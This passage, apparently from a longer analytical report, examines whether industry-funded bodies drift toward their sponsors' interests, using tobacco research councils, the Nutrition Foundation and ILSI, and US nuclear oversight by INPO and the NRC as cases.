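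Legg and colleagues do not claim that anyone at the foundation meant to serve the tobacco industry. They relied mainly on public documents, which rarely show intent. They also looked for known industry methods without a comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the same habits they would have found at an ordinary health charity with strong opinions. *Keep it a secret* (Braznell, Laurence and colleagues, 2024) used 24 leaked documents from Philip Morris International and its Japanese affiliate, which gave better access to private motives. Braznell, Laurence and colleagues concluded that the documents suggest the company still exploits science for profit, but this is evidence more about the company's own research practices than about the foundation's.

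The company and the foundation ended their agreement in 2023 with a final payment. In 2024 the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and said it would take no more tobacco industry money. Legg and colleagues stopped collecting data in 2021, so their study cannot show whether the foundation's research changed after the split. Repeating the study on later publications would help test dependence on a funder, although the final payment may keep tobacco money in the foundation's budget for years.

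### Why the council was captured from the start

Carpenter and Moss wrote their three-part test for regulators, so it applies to the council only by analogy. The test requires a standard of the public interest, which the companies supplied in the Frank Statement, and industry action and intent, which the 2006 findings document at length. It also requires a shift away from the public interest, and the council does not fit that part. The executives had agreed on the plan to create controversy before the committee existed, so it had no earlier, independent period to drift from. The case supports Stigler's view that an industry can build a body for its own benefit, but not Bernstein's account of early zeal followed by decline.

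The records of the December 1953 meeting make this provable. Without them, a historian could argue that the research programme was honest until 1966, when the special projects began, and that lawyers then corrupted it. The Panzer memo alone would not rule that out, because Panzer wrote it in 1972 and may have made the industry's past look more planned than it was. Papers from the founding show what the companies wanted when they chose the committee's name, managers and promises. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006) notes that Kessler ordered the companies to keep their litigation documents public for another 15 years, and an archive at the University of California, San Francisco, now holds more than 19 million documents from the industry.

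## From the Nutrition Foundation to the International Life Sciences Institute

American food companies set up the Nutrition Foundation, a research fund, twelve years before cigarette companies founded their research council. Both let scientists choose the grants. Nobody has found a plan to mislead the public behind the foundation. In 1985 it became part of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a nonprofit that critics regard as a food industry lobby. This history looks more like purpose drift than the tobacco council's does, although the evidence for it is thinner.

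### The Nutrition Foundation, 1942 to 1985

Marion Nestle, a nutrition professor at New York University who has no connection with the food company, recounts the Nutrition Foundation's history in *Managing conflicts in nutrition research*. Fifteen manufacturers, including Campbell's Soup, General Foods and Quaker Oats, each promised $10,000 a year for five years, and the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to head the trustees. By 1947, 54 companies were giving at least $500 a year. The foundation was to pay for basic research that would improve the health of the American public, and for applied research that would help food companies with technical problems and new products. The stated purpose therefore included the sponsors' interests from the first year.

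A committee of scientists picked the grants, but the trustees, some of whom came from food companies, had to approve them. Charles Glen King, who led the committee, wrote in a history of the foundation that the trustees had not denied or restricted any of the committee's recommendations in 21 years. King offered this as proof of independence. Nestle suspects that the scientists knew what the trustees and donors expected. The record fits both explanations, and the applications that the committee turned down would be more informative.

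The companies also got early news of results and informal access to leading nutrition scientists. In return, they accepted a charter that barred them from mentioning their membership in advertisements. In 1972 the foundation's president, William Darby, told the trustees that it would not become a lobbying agency and had to stay "scientifically detached" in debates affecting any part of the industry.

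The foundation's officials were less detached in public. In 1962 King told a reporter that *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, was "bordering on hysteria". In 1974 Darby accused critics of farm chemicals of a "McCarthyite" attack on the pesticide industry, and in 1982 he defended lean red meat against new dietary guidelines. Nestle chose these examples to support her argument, and both men may have believed what they said. The examples also don't show how often the foundation's officials said things that food companies disliked.

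### Why fewer sponsors might matter

Nestle blames the foundation's decline on changes outside it. The government had become a large funder of health research, most big food companies had closed their basic research units, and mergers had left fewer companies to contribute. The foundation's costs had meanwhile grown because it had added a journal, prizes, books and conferences to its grants.

A foundation with fewer sponsors depends more on each one. Suppose 50 companies give a foundation $10,000 each. If a sugar refiner dislikes a study and leaves, the foundation loses 2 per cent of its income and can probably ignore the loss. Mergers then turn the 50 companies into five, which give $100,000 each. The foundation's income is the same, but a single departure would now take away 20 per cent of it, and the managers have to think about whose jobs would go. The refiner may also now belong to the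 same company as a soft drinks firm and a bakery, so a study of sugar would offend a larger donor.

This is plausible, but the dates fit it poorly. King criticised Carson 23 years before the foundation lost its independence. Nestle does not give the number of donors in the 1980s, so there is no way to check whether officials became friendlier to industry as donors disappeared.

The merger with ILSI also brought in more sponsors. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wrote in *Industry Association Barred from Influencing International Health Standards* that ILSI represented several hundred corporations, including chemical and drug companies. Dependence on a few sponsors may explain why the foundation needed rescuing, but it explains ILSI's conduct less well.

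### ILSI's purpose and its rules

Alex Malaspina, a Coca-Cola executive, founded ILSI in 1978 and led it until 2001. Nestle writes that Coca-Cola and other food companies organised it to demonstrate the safety of caffeine, additives and other chemicals in food. On this account, ILSI was captured from the start, because it was set up to reach a particular conclusion. ILSI (2019) instead describes its history as forty years of public-private scientific partnerships for the public good. Its founding papers would be better evidence than either description.

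| Date | Body | Purpose | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Nutrition Foundation | Research to improve Americans' health and to help food companies with technical problems | 15 food manufacturers |
| 1978 | ILSI | To demonstrate that caffeine, additives and other chemicals in food are safe (Nestle's description) | Coca-Cola and other food companies |
| 2019 | ILSI | To provide science that "improves human health and well-being and safeguards the environment" | Mainly companies |
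| 2026 | ILSI | "Improving public and planetary health" by bringing experts together | Mainly companies, at least in Europe |

If Nestle is right about 1978, ILSI's wording has moved away from its sponsors, the opposite of what purpose drift predicts. But not all branches use the same language. ILSI Europe's *Our vision* gives its mission as "to provide guidance to the food sector through collaborative science", which puts the sponsors first.

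ILSI also has a rule that it "does not lobby, conduct lobbying activities, or make policy recommendations". Its branches may give regulators facts, but they may not propose policies or promote their members' commercial interests. At least half the members of every board must come from the public sector.

### What the emails show

Two studies tested these claims against private correspondence. U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against food industry influence, used state freedom-of-information laws to request the emails of academics who had openly taken money from food and drink companies. Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019), in *Are industry-funded charities promoting “advocacy-led studies” or “evidence-based science”?*, analysed the 17,163 pages from five requests. Sarah Steele, a Cambridge researcher, and Gary Ruskin of U.S. Right to Know each read all of them. Steele, Ruskin and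 Stuckler (2020), in *Pushing partnerships*, searched 15,078 pages from four universities, about four-fifths of them from the University of Colorado. The two studies quote many of the same emails, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The emails show Malaspina looking for ways to influence health agencies. In 2015 he worried that Margaret Chan, head of the World Health Organization (WHO), would keep criticising sugary products, and wrote that "this threat to our business is serious". He asked Barbara Bowman, who ran the heart disease division at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, how to start a conversation with the WHO. Bowman suggested contacts at ILSI's China branch and the Gates and Bloomberg charities, among others. She left the agency after the exchange became public. Malaspina also called new American dietary guidelines "a real disaster" in a message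 to many people, including ILSI's executive director, Suzanne Harris.

ILSI (2019) replied that Malaspina had held no position there since 2001 and wrote as a retired private citizen. That is a good answer to the most quotable lines, and Harris's name on a list of recipients doesn't show that she agreed. But the reply doesn't apply to Michael Knowles, another former Coca-Cola executive, who remained an ILSI trustee until 2016. Knowles wanted the industry to use outside organisations, above all ILSI, to produce "credible, consensus science" on obesity, sugar and sweeteners. He added that ILSI should do this openly, with the best experts and full publication, so he may have seen no conflict between sound science and defending the industry's products.

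According to ILSI's internal papers, which are better evidence than anybody's emails, $11.6 million of its $17.7 million income in 2015 came from members. No known donor came close to dominating that total, as the largest in 2012 gave about half a million dollars each. But Coca-Cola gave $325,000 for 2014 and $350,000 for 2015 to two chosen programmes, one that paid for young scientists' travel and another that managed ILSI's dealings with the WHO and the UN's food agency. A company can therefore supply a small part of a body's income and still be an important sponsor of the work the company cares about most.

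Some people also held posts at both ILSI and public bodies. The director and deputy director of ILSI's China branch worked at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention. Alan Boobis chaired ILSI's trustees while chairing a UN panel on pesticides that assessed glyphosate, a weedkiller that mattered greatly to Monsanto, an ILSI donor. Steele and colleagues objected that the panel's report carried no conflict-of-interest statements, and ILSI answered that Boobis's statement was on the WHO's website. Both claims can be true, but neither shows whether the panel would have decided differently under another chair.

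The most serious error in the 2019 study concerned Mexico. ILSI had suspended its Mexican branch in 2015 after a conference that discussed soft drink taxes, and Steele and colleagues presented this as punishment for failing to promote the industry's message. ILSI then gave them minutes of a board committee's call, which described the branch's conduct as lobbying or advocacy. According to ILSI, the branch had appeared to support repealing Mexico's tax on sugary drinks. In November 2019 Steele and colleagues published a correction saying that readers should reinterpret the emails about Mexico accordingly. ILSI had enforced its rule against lobbying even though breaking it would have helped some of its members. It reinstated the branch in 2016, after requiring changes to the board.

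That episode shows the main limit of both studies, which is their reliance on selected emails. U.S. Right to Know requested the emails of people it chose for their known industry ties, and one of its own staff made the first selection from the pages. Steele and her co-authors looked for emails that contradicted their reading and reported finding none, but four pages from outside the batch overturned one of their conclusions. They published the emails they cited, so anyone can check the quotations. Selected emails can prove that a conversation took place, but not how typical it was or whether ILSI behaved differently in 2015 than in 1985.

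### The break with the World Health Organization

ILSI had held "official relations" with the WHO for more than twenty years, which let it attend the organisation's main meetings. The relationship had been in trouble before. *The Tobacco Industry and Scientific Groups ILSI*, a case study covering 1983 to 1998, concluded that certain tobacco companies had used ILSI for their own ends. ILSI has replied that it never admitted companies directly involved in tobacco, although for a time it accepted food businesses whose parent companies also sold cigarettes. The WHO's board reviewed the relationship in 2006 and kept it (WHO, *Decisions and list of resolutions*, 2006). Campaigners reported that the WHO had nevertheless barred ILSI from helping to set WHO health standards.

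The WHO ended official relations with ILSI in January 2015. A tobacco manufacturer reportedly owned a company that belonged to one of ILSI's branches. ILSI changed its bylaws on 17 January to exclude such companies and told the WHO two days later. According to WHO's *Reports of committees of the Executive Board* (2015), the reviewing committee thought the late change meant that ILSI had not been fully transparent, and it could not verify that the company had left. It called the collaboration beneficial but recommended ending official relations. In *ILSI’s Official Relations with the World Health Organization Discontinued* (2015), Eric Hentges, who ran ILSI's North American branch, confirmed the Executive Board's decision to his trustees that April and told them that joint projects would continue.

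Both studies by Steele and her co-authors date the break to 2017, although the 2019 study also quotes Hentges's email, which dates it to 2015. The 2019 study attributes the WHO's withdrawal to ILSI's efforts to influence policy, but the WHO's paper gives tobacco ownership and poor transparency as the reasons and does not mention sugar. The break is therefore weak evidence that the WHO had caught ILSI lobbying for food companies.

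### Sponsors leave, and ILSI reorganises

The chocolate maker Mars announced in 2018 that it would leave ILSI because it did not want to be involved in "advocacy-led studies". One such study was a review that questioned the evidence behind official limits on sugar. ILSI's North American branch paid for it. At first, its authors disclosed only that ILSI had funded the work. After the Associated Press wrote about the paper, they added that ILSI had reviewed and approved the scope of their plan, but insisted that they had done the work independently. Mars complained that the paper made all industry-funded research look bad.

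A sponsor had left because the body seemed too friendly to sponsors, which supports the idea that companies sometimes need the bodies they fund to be credible. Other departures are harder to interpret. Bloomberg's *Coca-Cola Severs Longtime Ties With Pro-Sugar Industry Group* (2021) reports that Coca-Cola ended its membership in January 2021 after what the company called a routine review. KFF Health News' *Coca-Cola Ends Relationship With Powerful Pro-Sugar Group ILSI* lists the food company Nestlé among those that had also cut ties.

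In November 2018, ILSI replaced its members, all of them companies, with its own branches, which are nonprofits. The number of branches fell from 17 in 2019 to 10 in 2022. The North American branch renamed itself the Institute for the Advancement of Food and Nutrition Sciences, as Quality Assurance Magazine's *Leading Scientists Launch IAFNS to Promote Collaborative Research* reported. By 2025, ILSI again had a branch for the United States and Canada. In 2022, the federation shortened its name to ILSI. ILSI (2022) attributed the name change to a refined mission and new governance, while U.S. Right to Know saw it as an attempt to escape bad press.

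The new structure moved the companies down a level but did not remove them. ILSI Europe's *Vision, Mission and Structure* says that its activities are funded mainly by member companies, and ILSI Europe (2025) still listed company commitments in its research plans for 2026. If several large donors have left and not been replaced, the remaining donors should have gained influence. ILSI's accounts and project lists since 2018 would allow a fairer test of this than any evidence available for the 1980s.

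### Biased studies and drifting purposes

There is much better evidence that sponsored research tends to favour the sponsor. Lisa Bero of the University of Colorado summarised studies that pool the results of many others at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). One, covering almost 3,000 drug studies, found that those with industry sponsors were more likely to report that the drug worked. Another found that industry-funded research on dairy food and heart disease reported a larger effect in dairy's favour than the other studies, which together found almost none. Steele and her co-authors cite a review in which papers funded by the food industry were five times more likely to report no link between sugary drinks and weight gain.

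Bero's most dramatic figure is that reviews paid for by tobacco companies were almost 90 times more likely to conclude that secondhand smoke was harmless. The difference is enormous, but the figure is probably a ratio of odds, which can sound larger than it is. If 90 per cent of one group of reviews reach a conclusion and 10 per cent of another do, the first group is nine times as likely to reach it, but its odds are 81 times as high.

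Industry-sponsored trials scored about as well as others on the usual checks for bias, so poor methods do not seem to explain the drug results. Sponsors can get favourable results by choosing the question or withholding disappointing findings. Of 19 industry trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain, seven were never published.

None of this measures drift. If 70 per cent of a foundation's papers favoured its sponsors in 1950 and 70 per cent still did in 2000, its research might be biased, but the foundation would not have drifted. Another foundation might publish flawless papers throughout while its grants shifted from the effects of sugar to the benefits of exercise. Pooling those papers would reveal no bias, even though the foundation had drifted a long way toward the interests of companies that sell soft drinks.

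Something like the second case may have happened at ILSI. U.S. Right to Know's *ILSI is a food industry lobby group* cites the Harvard scholar Susan Greenhalgh, who argued that Coca-Cola used ILSI between 1995 and 2015 to promote exercise as the answer to obesity and build that idea into Chinese policy. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2019), ILSI's China branch disputed Greenhalgh's first articles. A separate analysis that Bero cited found that Coca-Cola was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar, but the analysis covered the company's own funding, not ILSI's. ILSI can also point to work that was inconvenient for food companies, including papers on trans fats and on acrylamide, a possible carcinogen in fried potatoes. Steele and her co-authors conceded in 2020 that it was still unclear whether ILSI's advocacy affected the content of the research it funded. Sorting the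 foundation's and ILSI's grants by topic and year, from 1942 onward, would show whether the agenda shifted and whether any shifts coincided with changes in sponsors.

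## Nuclear safety in the United States: the regulator and the industry's own inspectors

Companies that disliked what the International Life Sciences Institute had become could leave it, as Mars did, but a nuclear plant owner cannot so easily escape the effects of another owner's mistakes. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant contained the meltdown, but the public reaction kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than thirty years.

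Two bodies have inspected American plants since then. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them to shut down. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) belongs to the plant owners, who created it after the accident and pay for it. If funding alone determined how a body behaved, INPO would be very lenient.

### How INPO inspects the companies that pay for it

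A presidential commission on the accident told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Nuclear plant owners founded INPO two months later, in December 1979, "to promote the highest levels of safety and reliability" in running their plants. One of the founders says in an NRC transcript that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation".

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill. It reported that each reactor owner paid INPO according to the number of reactors it had, and that INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million. The owners' senior executives, mostly chief executives, sat on INPO's board and approved the budget.

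INPO inspected each of the 66 American sites every two years. A team of about 20 people worked for five or six weeks, including two weeks at the plant. Roughly a third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies for that one inspection. They watched how people worked, including how operators handled simulated emergencies, without using a checklist. INPO matched the industry's salaries so that its inspectors would know as much as the people they inspected. On Kwak's account of cultural capture, these close ties to the industry should make inspectors sympathetic to the plants, but they also give inspectors a good idea of where a plant might hide its problems.

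INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. At a conference held most Novembers, INPO's president showed the chief executives every site's grade in a private room. About 40 per cent of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and the rest had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot to the heads of the other companies, who might offer to lend staff. At the dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1, a grade that a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award.

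Insurance gave executives another reason, besides avoiding embarrassment, to care about INPO's grades. The owners insure their plants against damage and lost output through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that charged less for sites with good grades. It also required each owner to belong to INPO or prove that it had equivalent oversight. By the time of the spill commission's report, no owner had tried to do without INPO.

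INPO gave the results only to the companies' chief executives and site managers, and it removed the site's name when it passed on a lesson to other plants. It met the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and told the agency if it found serious problems at a particular plant. INPO had no legal power to make companies shut a plant or delay its opening, but World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* says it sometimes persuaded them to do so in its first 15 years.

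### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

INPO's best-known success was at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Much of the evidence comes from a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent to a member of the company's board. Austin, of Philadelphia Electric, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988), and it later became public.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and warns the company's two top executives |
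| December 1985 | INPO inspects again, earlier than normal, and gives the plant a 5 |
| Late 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the grade to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down after reports of operators sleeping on shift |
| September 1987 | INPO lowers the grade to 5 again |
| January 1988 | Pate writes to the board and asks the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC |

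The spill commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate gave a different cause in his letter. The company had hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators behave more professionally. The engineers went to the NRC when management did nothing about what they saw. In another NRC transcript, the agency's chairman, Lando Zech, also says the order followed an investigation that confirmed allegations of sleeping.

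INPO therefore deserves less credit for the shutdown than the spill commission gave it. The commission said a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but the plant ran for about 15 months after INPO first gave it that grade. INPO also raised the grade a few months before the NRC acted. The company's investigation later heard allegations that nearly every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the months before the shutdown. The NRC had been slow too. It had criticised the plant's management in a report in June 1986, and its chairman had met the chief executive privately that November.

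INPO was much tougher afterwards. Philadelphia Electric blamed the plant's staff, but Pate blamed head office and called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". Philadelphia Electric's chief executive complained at one meeting that INPO was raising all these problems just after the company had reorganised. INPO convened an industry panel, which attacked the company's recovery plan, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

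INPO helped to remove the executives of a company that pays for it, so it was not simply serving its sponsors. But it had been warning those executives since 1984 with little effect, and they left only after the NRC had closed the plant. Zech had also rebuked them in public, and his spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO's influence over a stubborn member seems to have depended heavily on the NRC's power to stop that member from earning money.

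### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002 FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the plant's reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten almost through six inches of steel. If the remaining metal had given way, the plant would have needed its emergency systems to keep the reactor cool.

Both the regulator and the industry's own inspectors had missed the cavity. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how NRC inspectors knew of signs of leaks and corrosion but did not recognise their importance. According to the NIRS, a group critical of nuclear power, the NRC shelved an order to shut Davis-Besse in 2001 after FirstEnergy resisted, and let the plant run until 16 February 2002. CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* reported that the agency said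 it had not thought the extra weeks carried much risk. Three engineers the auditors consulted concluded that the agency's reasons "lacked credibility", CBS News reported, and the NRC had documented the decision too poorly for them to judge whether it was reasonable.

The regulator appears to have given way to the company, but FirstEnergy had also withheld information, for which it paid a record $34 million in fines (Toledo Blade, *FirstEnergy acted appropriately over Davis-Besse event, NRC says*, 2010). An NRC task force blamed the agency, the owner and the wider industry for failing to learn from earlier leaks (*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*).

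INPO's report on the case leaked to the *New York Times*. Schaefer (2002), in *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*, wrote that the report traced the damage to putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem. INPO was therefore willing to be blunt about one of its members, at least in private and after the damage was known. Its earlier assessment of the plant is more important. INPO inspected every site every two years, so its inspectors had probably been there while the acid was leaking. Either they gave the plant a good grade and missed the danger, or they gave it a bad one and pressure from other executives did not work.

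### The objection to secrecy

The grades are secret, so outsiders cannot find out which of these happened. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the nuclear industry, has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays it. A public body could answer that question by publishing its reports.

Secrecy does have a purpose, because a plant manager who expects a finding to appear in the newspapers or in a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet about a near miss. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes the combination of harsh criticism and privacy as essential to INPO's method. INPO's private reports on Peach Bottom offer some support, since they were scathing, but they failed to change the company for more than two years.

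The insurer and the NRC can both check INPO's work to some extent, but neither is an ideal judge of it. The insurer's members are the plant owners, and the NRC works closely with INPO. The two jointly prepared the *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (NRC, 2019), the country's report under an international safety treaty. In December 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's evaluations with the NRC's and reported many differences. A senator asked the NRC to explain them, according to a letter from the agency (1994). Outsiders need this kind of evidence, although such differences do not show which body was stricter. INPO could probably publish its grades after a ten-year delay without making anyone less candid today.

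### Whether INPO made the plants safer

American plants improved a great deal after INPO was founded. Claims Journal reports that reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and over 90 per cent by 2010. The spill commission found that there were far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and that what it called collective radiation accident rates had fallen sixfold since the 1980s.

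These figures are weaker evidence of INPO's effect than they appear. They compare later years with the years just after the accident, so they cannot show whether plants were already improving before 1979. The year after the accident may also have been unusually bad. The time a reactor spends running measures output. Good maintenance raises it, but so does postponing an inspection, which is roughly what happened at Davis-Besse.

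The main evidence for the years before the accident is descriptive. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews, depicts safety practices before 1979 as appalling and credits INPO with much of the change that followed. Interviews are a good way to learn how a secretive organisation works, but people who took part in a reform may overrate it.

At least three other things could have produced the same improvement:

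- The NRC tightened its rules and enforced them more strictly after the accident, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts.
- Control rooms, simulators and training all got better. INPO had a hand in some of this, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the technology.
- Owners lost money whenever a reactor stood idle. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells its electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour. Running 90 per cent of the time instead of 60 would bring in about $105 million more a year, which is more than INPO's entire budget in 2010.

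Researchers cannot easily separate these causes, because every owner belonged to INPO and every plant answered to the NRC. There is nothing like the Scaffold Council to compare the plants with. The spill commission credited INPO only "in part", and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

### Why shared losses can keep an inspector strict

The owners wanted strict inspections because the public and the government may respond to an accident at one plant by closing others. Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

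Suppose 26 companies own one nuclear plant each, and one of them can save $20 million a year by delaying maintenance. The delay adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident each year. An accident would cost that company $5 billion and each of the other 25 companies $2 billion in closed plants and cancelled projects. The company's own expected loss is $5 million a year, so the delay is profitable for it. But the other companies' combined expected loss is $50 million a year, so they would pay for an inspector to prevent the delay. If all 26 delayed maintenance, each would save $20 million a year but expect to lose $55 million, so even a company that wants leniency for itself should vote for a strict inspector.

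Shared losses can make an industry's inspector strict enough to protect the industry, but that may not be strict enough to protect everyone else. Suppose, in the same calculation, that an accident would also do $300 billion of harm to people nearby, and that the owners would not have to pay for it. (American law does limit their liability.) A precaution that removes the added risk would then save the public $300 million a year for each plant. If it cost each company $60 million a year, the companies would still reject it, because it would save each of them only $55 million.

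Oil companies also share a reputation, but their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, spent years resisting a federal rule that would have required every offshore operator to have a full safety management system. Drilling in the US Gulf of Mexico continued despite 79 reported losses of well control from 1996 to 2009. An oil company had less reason than a nuclear operator did to fear that a competitor's accident would put it out of business. Cigarette companies also depended on each other's reputations, but honest research threatened every company's sales, so they shared an interest in avoiding it.

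Shared losses therefore explain INPO's severity after Peach Bottom well, but they should have less effect on slow damage that nobody sees. They also depend on a government that would close plants after an accident. If the NRC became much more forgiving, the owners would have less reason to police each other.

### The split of 1974 and the regulator's sponsors

Before 1975 a single federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Its managers had to show Congress new reactors, so they had little reason to welcome inspectors who delayed them. Congress split up the agency in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving licensing and regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to a forerunner of the Department of Energy. The Supreme Court later said that Congress wanted to "prevent safety from being compromised by promotional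 concerns" (quoted in Ezell, Gamin and colleagues, 2024, *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act*, a paper by the NRC's lawyers).

The separation was never complete. *Commissioner Marzano's Comments on SECY-24-0083* (2025) quotes a 1975 letter to the first NRC chairman from Abraham Ribicoff, who led the Senate committee behind the 1974 Act. Ribicoff wrote that the NRC should not be "insensitive to the national need" for a strong and reliable nuclear industry.

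The NRC also gets its money from the companies it regulates, through annual fees that Schaefer reported in 2002. The fees give the companies less leverage than they seem to, because Congress controls the budget and reactor owners, unlike some banks before the financial crisis, cannot take their fees to a different regulator. The sponsors with the most power over the NRC are Congress and the president. Congress writes the NRC's laws and has often threatened to cut its budget, while the president nominates its five commissioners and chooses the chairman.

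Critics accused the NRC of leniency long before its mission statement changed. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the government watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing from at least 62 plants. The group says the NRC had classed some of these issues as resolved as early as 1978. *The Nation* blames a Republican Congress for weakening nuclear safety in the 1990s. Even if the critics were right and the NRC was captured, the capture was probably weak, since few people would have preferred to have no nuclear regulator.

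### How the mission statement changed

In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, a law meant to speed up the building of new reactors. Section 501 gave the NRC a year to rewrite its mission statement. The NRC had to state that regulation would be "efficient" and would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society, while keeping the mission statement consistent with the Acts of 1954 and 1974. Ezell and colleagues note that Congress had never before told the NRC what to include in its mission statement.

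An early draft would have gone further by amending the 1974 Act itself to make it part of the NRC's mission to "improve the general welfare", but Congress dropped that phrase. The lawyers concluded from this and the rest of the Act's history that the NRC was still a "non-promotional" regulator and could not weigh wider social benefits when deciding whether a reactor was safe.

Exchange Monitor (2024) reported that the staff suggested keeping the old sentence and adding a second one about efficiency. The commissioners chose a different text, which the NRC (2025) announced on 24 January. The earlier entries in this table come partly from *Commissioner Caputo's Comments on SECY-24-0083*.

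| Year | What the NRC is to do about safety | What it is to do about nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Regulate so that public health, security and the environment "are protected" | Act consistently with safe nuclear power as "a legitimate and important national goal", without being promotional |
| 1990 | "ensure adequate protection" | Take the main federal responsibility for achieving the same national goal |
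| 1997 | "ensure adequate protection" of health and safety | Regulate it |
| 2022 | "provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of health and safety | License and regulate it |
| 2025 | Protect health and safety "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technologies | Enable it through "efficient and reliable" regulation, "for the benefit of society and the environment" |

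In the 2022 text, the NRC's purpose was protection, and licensing was a means to it. The 2025 text still puts protection first, but says that the NRC achieves it by enabling the use of nuclear technology. Taken literally, this is odd, because an agency that refuses a licence to a dangerous reactor protects people without enabling anything. The new text also drops the phrase "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", although the law still requires that standard.

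Christopher Hanson, who chaired the commission when it voted, argued in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083* (2025) that Congress had told the NRC to avoid unnecessary limits, which is different from telling it to bring about an outcome. He also thought the words about benefiting society were redundant, because the NRC could only decide whether a use was safe and secure. Caputo wanted the statement to open with "enables", and wrote that the NRC should be enabling nuclear energy "rather than encumbering it".

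The 2025 wording partly returns to an older one, so comparing it only with the 2022 text would make the change look larger than it was. The 1990 mission text included support for nuclear power as a national goal, but this had disappeared by 1997. Caputo also found the word "enable" in the NRC's strategic plan for 2004 to 2009. However, no earlier text in the table described enabling deployment as the way to protect people.

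### The executive order and what followed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025, four months after the new statement. According to the NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025), the order states that the agency's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", "just as the Congress directed". It also requires the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power when it licenses reactors. Congress had asked only that the NRC not limit nuclear power unnecessarily, and the agency's lawyers had advised that wider benefits did not belong in its safety findings.

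POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) sets out the order's other demands. The NRC had 18 months to rewrite its regulations. It had to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of old ones within 12. It also had to replace its cautious model of radiation risk, which assumes that any dose does some harm. The goal was to quadruple nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. The order also suggested that hourly fees gave the NRC a reason to "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development", whereas the usual worry is that industry funding makes a regulator too lenient.

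By May 2026 the NRC had issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, approved the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan and renewed 18 operating licences. It had also finished a new licensing framework 21 months before Congress's deadline. In October it completed the first major change to its reactor rules under the order. The change lets applicants reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactors. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics feared this would bypass independent review. In response, the NRC added a clause saying the rule did not change its safety standards.

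The NRC also made a concession in its new hearing rules. They set strict deadlines for settling challenges to a licence, but the agency dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

On 17 November the NRC published a rule that narrows the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) says the committee would lose, among other things, automatic review of licence renewals, regular reviews of the NRC's safety research and the right to a reply within 90 days when it recommends a new rule. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December. The NRC has also been losing staff. Bradley Crowell, a commissioner who had helped write the new mission statement,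 told senators in May 2026 that "very senior, most experienced" people had left.

### Capture or correction

Those who see capture can point to the official wording, which in ten months went from not limiting nuclear power unnecessarily, to enabling it, to facilitating it. Nuclear executives stood beside the president when he signed the order. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* quotes one of them, the head of the largest plant operator, complaining about "answering silly questions, not the important ones". The 1974 split was meant to protect the NRC from pressure to promote the industry, and the order brings some of that pressure back.

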